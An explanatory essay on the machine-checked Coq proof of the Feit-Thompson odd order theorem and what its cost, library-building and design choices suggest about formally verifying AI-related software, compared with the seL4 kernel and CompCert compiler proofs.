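# What the formal proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem implies about machine-checked safety proofs for AI software

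## Machine-checked proof and the inference from a theorem to software

In 1963, Walter Feit and John Griggs Thompson proved the Feit-Thompson theorem, a result in algebra also known as the odd order theorem. From 2006 to 2012, Georges Gonthier and a team at a joint laboratory of Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step. They used a program called Coq, now renamed Rocq. Programs of this kind can also check proofs about software, such as a proof that an operating system never lets one application read another's memory.

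Some researchers want to base AI safety on such proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that it will soon be technically feasible to build even very powerful AI that provably meets human-specified requirements. The Feit-Thompson project is an obvious precedent to cite, but it is surprisingly unclear whether it supports or weakens their case.

### What a proof assistant does

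Coq is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions and proofs that a computer checks step by step. AI agents (language models that work in a loop with tools) now write them too. Lean and Isabelle are other proof assistants. *Machine-checked mathematics* (Mahboubi 2016) describes the parts they share: a formal language with rigid rules, a checker that mechanically accepts or rejects each proof, and a much larger body of tools that make the language easier for people to use. Mahboubi, who worked on the Feit-Thompson project, stresses that anyone who trusts the checker can trust every proof it accepts, so it is worth keeping the checker small and separate. The checker in HOL Light, another proof assistant, is about 400 lines of code, according to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales 2014).

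Here is a complete theorem with its proof, in Lean:

```
theorem sum_of_odds (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  exact hm.add_odd hn
```

The first line names the theorem and lists its assumptions: m and n are integers, m is odd (labeled hm), and n is odd (labeled hn). The second line states the conclusion, that the sum is even. The third line is the proof, which is short because it applies a fact already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and proved theorems. Without the assumption that n is odd, the checker rejects the proof.

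Someone who trusts the checker can skip the third line, however long it gets. A human still needs to read the first two lines and the definitions of "Odd" and "Even", because the checker would also accept a proof about badly chosen definitions.

### The theorem

Loosely, a group is a collection of reversible operations that can be done one after another, such as the turns of a Rubik's Cube, which is Gonthier's example. More exactly, it is a set with an associative way of combining two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The order of a group is the number of its elements.

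Mathematicians break a finite group into simple groups somewhat as they break an integer into primes, although simple groups are much more varied than primes. A finite group is solvable if all of its pieces are of the simplest kind, cyclic groups with a prime number of elements. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, by Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, uses an equivalent definition: there is a chain of subgroups from the trivial group up to the whole group, each subgroup is normal in the next (so that the quotient can be formed), and in every quotient the order in which elements are combined makes no difference.

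The theorem is that every finite group of odd order is solvable. It does not apply to the Rubik's Cube, where four quarter turns of a face bring back the start, so that the order of the group is a multiple of four. In Coq the statement is barely longer than in English:

```
Theorem Feit_Thompson (gT : finGroupType) (G : {group gT}) :
  odd #|G| -> solvable G.
```

William Burnside had conjectured this in 1911. Feit and Thompson's proof ran to 255 pages and filled a whole issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. It was the first major step towards the classification of all finite simple groups, and according to Hales it led to many more long proofs, one of them 1,221 pages. Referees struggle to check proofs of such length. Jean-Pierre Serre argued for years with group theorists about whether the classification counted as a theorem.

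Nobody seriously doubted the odd order theorem, though, and Mahboubi writes that finding errors was not the team's main motive. They were testing the method on a known result. They chose this proof because it draws on so much algebra that a library able to support it would support a great deal else.

### From theorems to programs

Proving a program correct means treating it as a mathematical object and proving something about every possible run. Testing can cover every run only in tiny cases, since even a function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs.

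A proof about a program shows that it meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. The specification of a program that sorts a list must say that the output is in increasing order and that it contains exactly the items of the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns the empty list would satisfy the specification. A program is functionally correct if it meets its specification on every input. Often people want less than that, only that some particular bad event never happens, and this requirement is called a safety property. The term is older than the field of AI safety and much narrower than "safety" as used in that field.

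Coq can express both mathematics and software specifications because it has a rich type system. Robert Constable, a computer scientist, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2014 that such types can describe essentially any programming task in full detail. But proofs about software and proofs in mathematics tend to use different kinds of argument. Gonthier and colleagues note that software proofs commonly proceed by case analysis and structural induction, which proves a claim for the smallest pieces of data and then for each way of building larger ones. The proof of the odd order theorem required a far wider range of arguments.

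"AI software" is too broad a phrase to reason about, because it covers three things that differ a good deal in what one could try to prove about them.

Much of AI software is conventional code around a model: the kernel (the core of an operating system, which allocates memory and keeps programs apart), compilers, the sandbox that confines an agent's actions, and the cryptography that protects stored data. This code would look much the same in a payroll system. People have already proved some of it correct. According to Heiser's *seL4*, seL4 was the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its implementation is correct, subject to stated assumptions. CompCert, a realistic C compiler, has a correctness proof in Coq.

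The software that trains and runs models is also ordinary code. It computes gradients, updates weights and multiplies very large matrices on many processors at once. Textbook formulas are a natural specification for it, but they use real numbers and hardware rounds its results, so somebody has to decide how much deviation counts as correct. A proof that the training code implements its algorithm correctly would not show what sort of network the algorithm produces.

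A trained network is a very long list of numbers that no programmer chose. Some narrow properties of it can be stated formally, but nobody has a formal statement of "gives good advice". A LessWrong post, *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, presents the idea of writing alignment down as a specification and proving an AI "correct" against it as a straw man that its author explicitly does not believe. Tegmark and Omohundro's approach combines formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute internally. In the version described in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, a very capable AI exports what it has learned into code that it can prove safe. If that worked, it would avoid the problem with networks by turning part of the network into conventional code.

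### The hopes of 2012

In October 2012, Knies gave Microsoft's account of the project in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. Andrew Blake, who directed the company's Cambridge laboratory, said in the article that the work had put Coq under strain and so strengthened it, and that people also used Coq to verify security-critical code. Blake thought the result "could affect profoundly both computer science and mathematics."

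Knies hopes that the Feit-Thompson proof might lead to "similarly big results in proofs of programs", but gives no argument for this. Gonthier's comments to Knies are almost entirely about mathematics and about making computers into tools for handling mathematical knowledge. The article does reprint a passage about program proofs from Gonthier's 2008 essay on the four-colour theorem. In it, Gonthier says that computer science had been working out formal program proofs for some thirty years, with code that records why the machine should do something as well as what it should do. He adds that formal proofs were very difficult to produce.

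By 2012, machines had already checked proofs about real software, including CompCert (2005) and seL4 (2009), which Gonthier and colleagues cite as earlier successes. The formal proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem could still add evidence about scale, and their paper ends by claiming that "we are now ready for theorem proving in the large."

### Two readings of the same six years

On the pessimistic reading, the six years spent on this one theorem imply that proofs about large programs are out of reach. Specialists had already spent decades polishing the proof into two books, and no one disputed the result, but a team (fifteen people signed the paper) still needed that long to produce a version the checker accepted. A large program has no comparable proof to start from. Its developers change it every week, and it may run to millions of lines.

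This argument is a reconstruction, but its central premise appears in print. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a post by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq, lists the theorem beside CompCert and seL4 and says that the bottleneck had always been human effort. But the post then argues that AI may be removing that bottleneck.

Optimists emphasize that the team finished the proof. Gonthier recalled that when he first laid out the plan, his colleagues' reaction was that he had "delusions of grandeur", and that people considered the proof out of reach when the project began. If Coq could handle that proof, optimists argue, it can handle proofs about large programs, which are longer but use simpler reasoning.

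Identifiable writers have made parts of this argument. In *This is really the End*, a blog post from the days after the proof was complete, ezyang concluded that theorem proving in Coq "does scale", at least to a proof of this size, and described the theorems found in ordinary software as "superficial but large". Hales concluded from this and two similar projects that mathematicians can formalise any proof, however long or complex, which means rewriting it so that a proof assistant accepts it. Hales was talking about mathematics, and the last step, from there to large software, is again a reconstruction.

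The best support for the optimists is an argument Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2005, before the formal proof was finished. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes him on AI systems that rewrite their own code. Yudkowsky argued that if the underlying logic is consistent, a checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. Machine checking, unlike human refereeing, doesn't get worse as a proof gets longer. The end of the Feit-Thompson formalization was no less reliable than the beginning, even after six years of accumulated proof, and this should carry over to software without much adjustment.

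Cook (2020) argues in *When are formal proofs worth the effort?* that formal proof is least worthwhile for famous, deep results such as the odd order theorem. It is most worthwhile for obscure, shallow claims, such as whether a company's security rules leave a gap, and these take far less work to formalise. If that is right, the six years spent formalising the theorem reflect a kind of difficulty that most software doesn't have. A commenter objected that real business systems have been added to for decades, and that most of the additions have side effects. That seems a fair warning that shallow claims can still be hard to prove.

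### Five premises

Both readings depend on premises about effort, size, expert time, the statement to be proved and what one has to trust. The first three concern how much work a proof takes, so anything that makes proofs easier to write changes them. The other two would remain even if writing proofs took no work.

AI is reducing the human labour that formal proof requires, which weakens the pessimist's assumption that past labour predicts future labour. In September 2026, Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* revisited a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes one work-week. At that rate, the 255-page Feit-Thompson proof would take one person about five years. Cook guesses that research papers take twenty times as long per page, which would make it a century. On the same assumption, formalising OpenAI's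 new 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow would have taken 132,800 hours of human work, but OpenAI had it checked in Lean in 17 hours. The first figure is human labour and the second is elapsed machine time, so their ratio doesn't measure the exact saving, but the reduction is clear. AI agents have also proved the odd order theorem again, in Lean, and Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, records that a community benchmark accepted the proof in July 2026.

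Program size matters because proofs about programs are longer than the programs themselves. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates 23 lines of proof for each line of seL4, which had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Linux has a few million lines, Gerwin Klein of the seL4 team told MIRI, so at the same ratio its proof would run to tens of millions of lines. One possible reply is that not all of a system's code has to be verified. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein sketches how a verified kernel might support assurance about systems of around a million lines.

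Expert time is scarcer than money. Kleppmann says that writing such proofs takes PhD-level training and that perhaps a few hundred people in the world can do it. A library helps because people who could not have done an expert's work themselves can reuse it, but an AI agent that writes the proofs would help more.

The theorem is a poor guide to software on the premise about the statement to be proved. Gonthier's team started with a statement that mathematicians had agreed on since 1911, and they could write it in bare Coq, without special notation, for anyone to inspect. Software seldom comes with such a statement. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* discusses a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to verify formally that what they make is safe for humans. The speaker calls this wildly past the state of the art, since biologists don't yet know what much human genetic material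 does. The speaker is broadly a fan of using AI to write formally verified software, so the scepticism is far more about specifications than about proofs.

The writers disagree most directly about what must be trusted. The CertiRocq developer says that someone who runs verified code through a verified compiler has to trust only the specification and the proof checker. Hales is more cautious. He says that all physical devices sometimes fail and that a correctness proof is about an idealised description of a thing. MIRI adds the example of attackers who break encryption by measuring a computer's power consumption, which security proofs usually leave out.

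Even in mathematics, a team may have formally proved the wrong thing. ezyang retells a story about an intern who kept getting faster at proving theorems, until an advisor noticed that the proofs exploited a flaw in the checker. ezyang thought the risk was very low for Feit-Thompson, because the formal proof closely follows the published one and a wrong definition would probably cause only a local problem that is easy to fix. A new program usually has no published proof to follow, so there is much less to reveal a wrong definition in its specification.

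## What the six years of work on the theorem were spent on

Most of the effort went into algebra that any specialist in group theory already knows. Gonthier and colleagues count more than 150,000 lines of Coq, with roughly 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems. Only about 40,000 of those lines correspond to the two books that contain the Feit-Thompson proof. The rest is background that readers of the books are expected to know and that Coq did not have.

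### Lines per page

The two books total about 250 pages, which makes 600 lines of Coq per page counting everything and 160 counting only the main proof. "A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem" gives the lower figure as four to five formal lines per line of text. Another theorem of the same length that rests on the same background should take about 160 lines per page, while a theorem in an area with no library would take closer to 600.

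Gonthier (2013), in *Software Engineering for Mathematics*, called the formal proof "comparable in size and abstraction level" to the textbook one. The formal proof has four or five times as many lines, so "comparable" is generous, but the claim would be plainly false without the library.

The published counts differ slightly. An email that team member Laurent Théry sent on the day the proof was complete, quoted by Knies, gives 170,000 lines, 15,000 definitions and 4,300 theorems. Théry seems to have swapped the last two numbers, since a library normally contains several theorems for each definition, and the later paper lists more theorems than definitions. Even with that corrected, his totals for lines and theorems are around 15 percent higher than the paper's, perhaps because the paper rounds down or covers different files. The paper also puts the preliminary theory at almost 80 percent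 of the total. Subtracting the other 40,000 lines leaves 73 percent of 150,000 or 76 percent of 170,000, so the larger total fits slightly better, but the preliminary theory makes up about three quarters of the lines either way.

### What the books take for granted

The main argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that some group of odd order is not solvable, and let G be a smallest such group. Then G is simple, and every subgroup other than G is solvable. The first half of the proof uses these facts to derive a detailed description of G's maximal subgroups (those with no other subgroup between them and G), which leaves five possible structures. The second half studies G through its characters. A character is a function that assigns to each element of the group the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix representing that element. Inequalities between characters rule out four of the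 five cases. The remaining case implies equations in a finite field, and Galois theory shows that these are contradictory.

A reader needs linear algebra, representation theory, character theory and Galois theory before starting the proof. Proof assistants had very little of this in 2006. *A Modular Formalisation of Finite Group Theory* (Gonthier, Mahboubi and colleagues, 2007) reports that most earlier attempts to formalise group theory had stopped at Lagrange's theorem, which students meet early in a first course. The theorem is that the order of a subgroup divides the order of the group. Mahboubi writes that the team had to formalise everything from the definition of the natural numbers to the end of the proof.

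The 2007 paper describes the project's first milestone. By then the team had about 14,400 lines, which covered almost everything in an introductory course on groups and included base libraries that Gonthier had written for a formal proof of the four-colour theorem. The finished work was more than ten times as long. Gonthier told Knies that in between, the team worked on algebra, then more advanced group theory, then character theory.

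### Why the definitions were the hard part

Gonthier and colleagues say that the most time-consuming part was "getting the base and intermediate libraries right". According to the 2007 paper, the difficulty in this was "having all the concepts working together well", while capturing the meaning of each concept was not much of a problem.

The main proof often uses a small commutative group in which every element other than the identity has the same prime order p, and treats it as a vector space over the field with p elements. Another group that acts on it then becomes a group of matrices, so the theorems of linear algebra apply. This switch takes half a sentence on paper, but in Coq a group and a vector space are different kinds of object. Unless their definitions allow for the switch, someone has to carry each theorem across by hand every time.

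A poor definition near the bottom of a library therefore keeps making extra work for everyone who builds on it, whereas nobody needs to look at a clumsy proof again once the checker has accepted it.

### Groups as subsets of a larger group

The numbers 0 to 11 form a group under addition that wraps round at 12, as on a clock. The subsets {0, 3, 6, 9} and {0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10} are also groups, and so is their intersection, {0, 6}.

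In Coq, every expression has a type, a label for the kind of thing it stands for. Gonthier's team gave a type of its own only to the large surrounding group, here the whole clock. They treated the smaller groups as subsets of it that contain the identity and the product of any two of their members, so the intersection of two groups is the intersection of two sets. If each group had its own type, which is the more obvious design, the 6 in one group and the 6 in the other would be different objects, and the intersection would make no sense until someone defined translations between the types.

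A few lines from teaching examples at AIST, a Japanese research institute, show the effect. Here gT is the surrounding type, G is a group inside it, and 1 is the identity element:

```
Check (1 : gT).
Fail Check (1 : G).
Check (1 \in G).
```

Coq accepts the first line because the identity has type gT. It rejects the second, as expected from the word "Fail", because the identity does not have type G. The third line expresses the identity's membership in G as an ordinary statement, which the lemma group1 proves.

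This loses less generality than one might expect, because two unrelated groups both sit inside their direct product, the group of pairs with one element from each. A theorem about subgroups of a common group therefore still covers them. Quotients are the main exception. The elements of a quotient G/H are blocks of elements of G, with their own operation, so they need a new type. All quotients by the same H share one operation, so the team used one type for them.

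### Operations that always return something

Mathematicians write G/H only if H is normal in G. Such conditional operations are awkward in type theory, because every expression that uses one has to include a proof of the condition. The team made these operations total, so that they return a value for any input, even if the value is useless.

The direct product of two subgroups, for example, requires that they share only the identity. If they share more, the library's version returns the empty set, which is not a group because it lacks an identity, so theorems about groups don't apply to it by accident. Similarly, a homomorphism (a function between groups that respects their operations) returns the identity for inputs outside the group it is defined on.

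The drawback is that some notation no longer means exactly what a textbook reader would assume. In the 2007 version of the library, G/H is defined even if H does not lie inside G, and then stands for what a textbook would write as GH/H, where GH is the set of products of an element of G and an element of H. A short lemma shows that the two are equal. The formal version of the second isomorphism theorem therefore has G/H where students would expect GH/H. Readers need to know this convention to interpret the theorem correctly. Many lemmas also have side conditions that users must check when applying them.

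### Letting Coq fill in what readers fill in

Suppose a proof needs the fact that f(G ∩ H) contains the identity, where G and H are groups and f is a homomorphism. No textbook author would bother to justify this. In Coq, the user applies group1, the lemma that every group contains the identity, which requires showing that f(G ∩ H) is a group.

The team had registered some general facts in advance, such as that the intersection of two groups is a group and that a homomorphism maps groups to groups. While Coq works out the types in an expression, it also searches these facts and chains them together, without showing the user. Gonthier and colleagues compare this to Prolog, a programming language that answers queries by chaining rules, and admit that programming the mechanism "can be quite tricky."

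Mahboubi illustrates the same point with the textbook formula for the determinant of a matrix, which is a sum over all permutations of a sign times a product of entries. A trained reader can tell that the sum and product use the addition and multiplication of whatever number system the entries come from, that the index runs from 1 to n, and that the sign is also an element of that number system. The formula omits these details, but a computer needs them all. A user who had to type them in everywhere would soon lose sight of the mathematics. With type inference, the Coq definition fits on about two lines.

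The team also built support for common patterns of argument. Mathematicians often say "without loss of generality, let x be at most y" and leave it to the reader to see why the other case is the same. The team's proof language, SSReflect, has a command for this that produces the exact statement the user must justify. Mathematicians also write chains of inequalities that begin and end with the same quantity, which forces every inequality in the chain to be an equality. To support this, the library pairs an inequality with the condition for equality. For instance, its version of 2mn ≤ m² + n² includes the fact that the two sides are equal exactly when m = n. The team calls this pairing a key ingredient in some of the advanced character theory.

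The only evidence of how much these choices mattered is testimony, because *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* does not compare the proof with a version that did without them. *The Rooster and the Butterflies*, a paper on the project's formal proof of a theorem about how groups break into simple pieces, describes the design choices as crucial to the success of the whole. Hales, an outsider to the project, writes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) that several other systems had elaborate hierarchies of algebraic structures, but none had gone as deep as the one for Feit-Thompson.

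### Building the same thing twice

Faults in a definition tend to appear only when somebody builds on it. That is probably why Gonthier and colleagues needed "systematic consolidation phases" after each round of new material.

Quotients were an early case. The team first represented a set by a function that returns true for members and false otherwise. In Coq's logic, two functions that agree on every input are not automatically equal, so two sets with the same members might not be equal either. This was especially troublesome for quotients, because the type of G/H depends on H. Theorems about quotients needed an extra assumption each time such a type occurred, and anyone applying them had to prove a special lemma for each assumption. The 2007 paper calls this "clearly unacceptable." The team switched to storing a function on a finite set as the list of its values. Two functions that agree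 everywhere then have the same list and are equal, so the extra assumptions were no longer needed.

The team tested whether the new definitions were practical by using them to prove some standard theorems. One was a counting lemma, which they used to show that there are 55 ways to colour the corners of a square with four colours, if colourings that differ only by a rotation or reflection count as the same. The proofs were relatively easy, which the team took as a sign that the base was solid enough to continue.

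The team also reworked more advanced parts of the mathematics. Character theory needs complex numbers, but characters only take values that are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. The team first constructed the real numbers of this kind and added the square root of minus one. They later replaced this with a construction that avoids the real numbers and uses Galois theory for one step. They also formalised a two-page combinatorial argument from the second book in three ways, first by hand, then with a proof found by an external solver, and finally by programming the search inside Coq. The last version is shorter than the handmade one, compiles twice as fast and omits some unnecessary steps in the book. Few of the other arguments in the books were suitable for automation.

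Coq was also changing during the project, though rarely in step with changes in type theory, according to Garillot (2012), a thesis by a member of the team. Because several people were working at different sites, the project needed uniform naming rules, coordination between parallel developments, and regular benchmarks against Coq.

All this will sound familiar to programmers, and Gonthier had been a programmer himself. *Foothills and cathedrals* (Gonthier, 2023), a talk on organising the libraries behind big proofs, describes a "personal journey" to the two big theorems that includes a 1994 project on the garbage collector of the programming language Caml, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs. Gonthier had also worked on the flight software of the Ariane 5 rocket. Some of the method that made the mathematics feasible therefore came from software, so at least the project's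 lessons about organising large proofs probably apply to software too.

The team could have avoided some of the work by assuming the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Coq's logic does not include it, but users can add it as an axiom. Without it, some results in representation theory have no proof, so the team proved weaker versions of them that were still strong enough for the main theorem. They say that a proof without added axioms was not their primary motivation. The Lean proof of 2026 uses Lean's three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, from which excluded middle follows.

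### How many person-years

The team does not seem to have published a person-year figure. Fifteen authors times six years gives ninety person-years, and Russinoff (2022), in *A Formalization of Finite Group Theory*, wrote that it would be "unsurprising" if the project had taken that much. Russinoff was not on the team but had just formalised some elementary group theory in another proof assistant, ACL2, as far as Cauchy's theorem (if a prime p divides the order of a group, some element has order p). Russinoff found the amount of work remaining between that and Feit-Thompson daunting.

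Ninety person-years is better read as an upper bound on the authors' own time. It assumes that all fifteen worked on nothing else from beginning to end, and the 2007 paper has only five authors. LRI (2013), a computer science laboratory near Paris, said in announcing a lecture by Gonthier that the work began in May 2006 and was "almost fulltime", though it is unclear for how many people. If only the five authors from 2007 had worked full-time throughout, the total would be about thirty person-years. Between thirty and ninety seems a fair guess. That range leaves out the earlier work on the four-colour theorem, from which the team took its proof language and base libraries.

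If time was proportional to the number of lines, the main proof took a little over a quarter of the total, or roughly 8 to 24 person-years. The true figure is probably lower, because the libraries reportedly took the most time. Either way, once the library existed, the work on the main proof was much closer to the five person-years implied by Barendregt and Wiedijk's textbook rate than to the century implied by Cook's guess. Any comparison with the labour behind seL4 can only be rough, because the range is so wide.

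### Mistakes in the books

In six years, the project found very little wrong with the texts it followed. Gonthier and colleagues say they had to "correct or rephrase a few arguments", but they don't list them, and "rephrase" presumably includes passages that were correct but hard to formalise. In a few places they went back to Feit and Thompson's original argument instead of the revised one.

The books did have ordinary gaps, where they leave out steps that an expert reader can supply. Reservoir's *odd-order* (2026), the page for the Lean proof, mentions that the project consulted the Coq version because its comments fill in steps that the textbooks skip.

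The team spent almost none of the six years finding the argument, because it was already in the books. People who verify a program usually have to find the argument as well as formalize it, so in this respect the project's effort per page is too low an estimate for software.

### The investment and the price

The team released the library as Mathematical Components, under an open-source licence, and others have built on it. According to the project's website, SSReflect is now part of the standard Coq distribution. The project's repositories include newer libraries, such as one for analysis, and some were updated in July 2026.

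The way the developers package the code today roughly separates the work that can be reused from the work that served only this theorem. Rocq's *coq-mathcomp-odd-order* (2025) contains the Feit-Thompson proof as a separate package that depends on the library. The 40,000 lines of the main proof have few other uses, because they prove facts about a group that turns out not to exist. The other 110,000 or more lines can be reused. Anyone who does algebra in Coq can use the linear algebra, while the advanced group theory has a much smaller audience.

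The supporting library also has to be built once for each proof assistant, unless somebody translates it. Mathlib lacked much of the finite group theory that the theorem needs, so the Lean project had to build it again, and according to Reservoir this theory makes up most of the project's code.

The algebra is of limited use for verifying software, since a kernel involves no characters or Galois groups. Cryptography is the most likely exception, because Gonthier told Knies that most cryptographic schemes are based on group theory. A team that verifies a kernel needs a different library, about memory, processors and the meaning of a programming language, and the first team to verify one has to build much of it. If the Feit-Thompson project is a guide, building that library could be most of the work, and later projects of the same kind should take much less. Six years is therefore a misleading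 estimate of the work per theorem, because it includes building a library that later proofs can reuse.

A proof that depends on a library needs maintenance because the library keeps changing. The November 2025 version of the Feit-Thompson package accepts only the 2.5 series of the library's character theory package, so its maintainers have to revisit it when a later series comes out. The theorem itself has not changed since 1963, but a program's developers may change both the code and what it is supposed to do, and then the part of the proof specific to that program needs work again.

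## How much work software proofs took before AI could write them

The best record of how much work it takes people to prove real software correct comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel developed in Australia. Its developers finished the main proof in July 2009 and published unusually detailed accounts of the time it took. Those figures are now out of date, because in 2026 two researchers working with AI agents verified another kernel, xv6, in 102 days. But people who claim that proofs about large software are out of reach still usually base the claim on seL4, and its records show which parts of such a proof take the most work.

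### The layers of the seL4 proof

seL4 is a microkernel, so it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. Device drivers and everything else run as ordinary programs on top of it. The team described the kernel in Isabelle at three levels of detail and proved that the levels agree. Their 2009 paper, which Klein wrote with Heiser and eleven others, illustrates the levels with the scheduler, which decides what runs next.

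The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how. Its scheduler picks any thread (a program's running sequence of instructions) that is ready, or else an idle thread. In the executable specification, the scheduler finds a thread by searching a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest. A tool generated this specification from a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. In the C code, the queues are linked lists in memory and the scheduler works by changing pointers. When both are written in the same notation, the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code.

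A lower layer refines a higher one if the higher one allows everything that the lower one can do. To prove this, the team defined which states of the two layers correspond, then showed that for every step the lower layer can take, the higher layer has a matching step that leads to corresponding states again. They used this method to prove that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and that the C code refines the executable one. The C code therefore never does anything the abstract specification rules out. It also follows that the kernel never crashes and that every system call finishes, provided that the compiler, the hardware and some unproved code behave as the team assumed.

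Proving invariants, facts that hold before and after every kernel operation, took 80 percent of the effort of connecting the two specifications, and proving the correspondence itself took the rest. One invariant is that each backward link in a list of threads points to the thread before it. Any operation that writes to memory might break the list, so the team had to prove each invariant for every operation, including those that have nothing to do with the list. They proved more than 150 invariants.

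### Reconciling the counts

Published sizes for the proof range from 150,000 to more than 600,000 lines, mainly because they cover different things. The handwritten proof specific to seL4 has about 165,000 lines, of which 110,000 connect the two specifications and 55,000 connect the C code to the executable specification. The 2009 paper's total of 200,000 also includes general libraries and tool-generated proofs. The project page of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, which the paper contradicts. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives "more than 150,000", which is consistent with 165,000.

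Later totals are higher because the project kept growing. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) counts 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications, including new proofs about security. The figure of more than 600,000, from *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017), also covers components that run on top of the kernel.

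The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code in 2009, which people often round to 10,000. The proof left out the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of C that start the machine, so it covered 7,500 lines. Kleppmann's ratio of 23 lines of proof per line of code is 200,000 lines of proof divided by the 8,700 lines of C. Counting only the handwritten proof lowers the ratio to 19, and dividing the handwritten proof by the 7,500 lines it covers gives 22.

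The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. Nine of these went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and eleven went into the proof specific to seL4. Of those eleven, eight were spent connecting the specifications to each other and three connecting them to the C code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so proving it correct took about nine times as much work as building it. The 25 person-years on the group's project page also include design, documentation and implementation.

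Code and proof together cost $362 per line, which was expensive but not unreasonable. Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high-grade security certificate that gives less assurance. They later put the cost at about five times that of good conventional engineering.

### CompCert, CertiKOS and the proof-to-code ratio

CompCert, a C compiler, is the other standard example. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved in Coq that the compiled program behaves in a way the source program allows. The work is usually said to have taken about six person-years and 100,000 lines of Coq. Those lines include both the compiler and its proof, since the compiler is also written in Coq, and there are very roughly five lines of proof for each line of program.

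That looks far better than seL4, but the ratio is a poor measure of efficiency. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog, attacks papers that use it to claim progress. Heiser's argument is that a stronger specification makes the proof longer while the code stays the same. Somebody who proves only that a sorting program's output is in order will get a lower ratio than somebody who also proves that it contains the right items. The post gives these sizes, in thousands of lines:

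| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 |

The developers of CertiKOS, another operating-system kernel, verified it in Coq. Its ratio is a little lower than seL4's, but it has twice as much proof per line of specification. Ironclad's developers used Dafny, a language whose tools pass most proof steps to an automatic solver, so Ironclad's low ratio reflects automation as well as a different specification.

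The ratio of proof to code also doesn't measure labour once machines write the proof. *SafeJIT* (2026), a verified engine that compiles programs while they run, has 75 lines of Lean per line of C, up from 45 in its initial version.

### Shallow but long

The seL4 proof and the formal proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem are about the same length, at 200,000 and at least 150,000 lines including libraries. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and a rough guess for the Feit-Thompson proof is 30 to 90. That is about 10,000 lines per person-year for seL4 and perhaps 1,700 to 5,000 for Feit-Thompson. The seL4 proof is in Isabelle and the Feit-Thompson proof is in Coq, so their lines are not quite equivalent, but the gap suggests that a line of software proof took less thought.

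Proofs of invariants took this much work because they consist mostly of the case analysis and induction that Gonthier and colleagues considered typical of software. One shows that if the invariant holds before an operation, it holds afterwards, and induction extends this to any number of operations. Each operation then splits into cases, one for every path through the code. Most cases are dull, such as showing that changing a thread's priority leaves the memory tables alone, but there are a great many of them because every operation must preserve every invariant.

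Some parts of the proofs are deep. When the seL4 kernel deletes an object and reuses its memory, no usable reference to the object may remain. Programs can use an object only through a capability, a token that grants permission, and the kernel keeps a tree of which capability comes from which. Searching the whole memory for references would be slow, so the kernel instead checks whether the capability for the block of memory has any children in this tree.

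The proof that this is enough depends on a chain of invariants. Every object still in use has a capability somewhere, and every capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability. So if the block's capability has no children, nothing inside the block is in use. People had to devise these invariants and prove that the whole kernel preserves them. According to the 2009 paper by Heiser and colleagues, invariants of this kind, specific to seL4's algorithms, took most of the proof effort.

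The seL4 team also found far more errors than the Feit-Thompson team had, because nobody had checked its program as thoroughly as the books the Feit-Thompson team worked from. Proving that the C code matched its specification uncovered 144 defects, after earlier use of the kernel had found 16. Most were simple, such as typos or misreadings of the specification, though many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The first stage had already led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them because of mistakes in the algorithms or the design. So part of the 20 person-years went into debugging, which any software project has to do in some form.

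Automation suits long runs of similar, easy cases, and seL4 used a good deal of it. For large parts of the code, tools could prove automatically that each reference still points to an object of the right type. NICTA's *Proof Engineering The Soft Side of Hard Proof* (2015), a set of slides from the institute that ran the project, counts 22,000 lemmas stated and 95,000 proved. Tools presumably generated the other 73,000.

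The tools of that period could not find the difficult invariants. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2017 that automated methods could not yet discover deep and large proofs by themselves, and that even fully automatic provers needed people to supply invariants. Heiser argued in 2025 that automatic solvers take little effort when they work but can handle only fairly simple specifications. Automation therefore removed much of the tedium but left people the work that required understanding the program. An AI agent that can also propose invariants is a bigger change than another improvement in solvers.

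### Two thousand person-years for a million lines

The seL4 proof covered ten thousand lines of C and took 20 person-years, or one person-year per 500 lines. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take 2,000 person-years. This estimate is the natural argument from seL4 against verifying large software, but it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in one direction or ten in the other.

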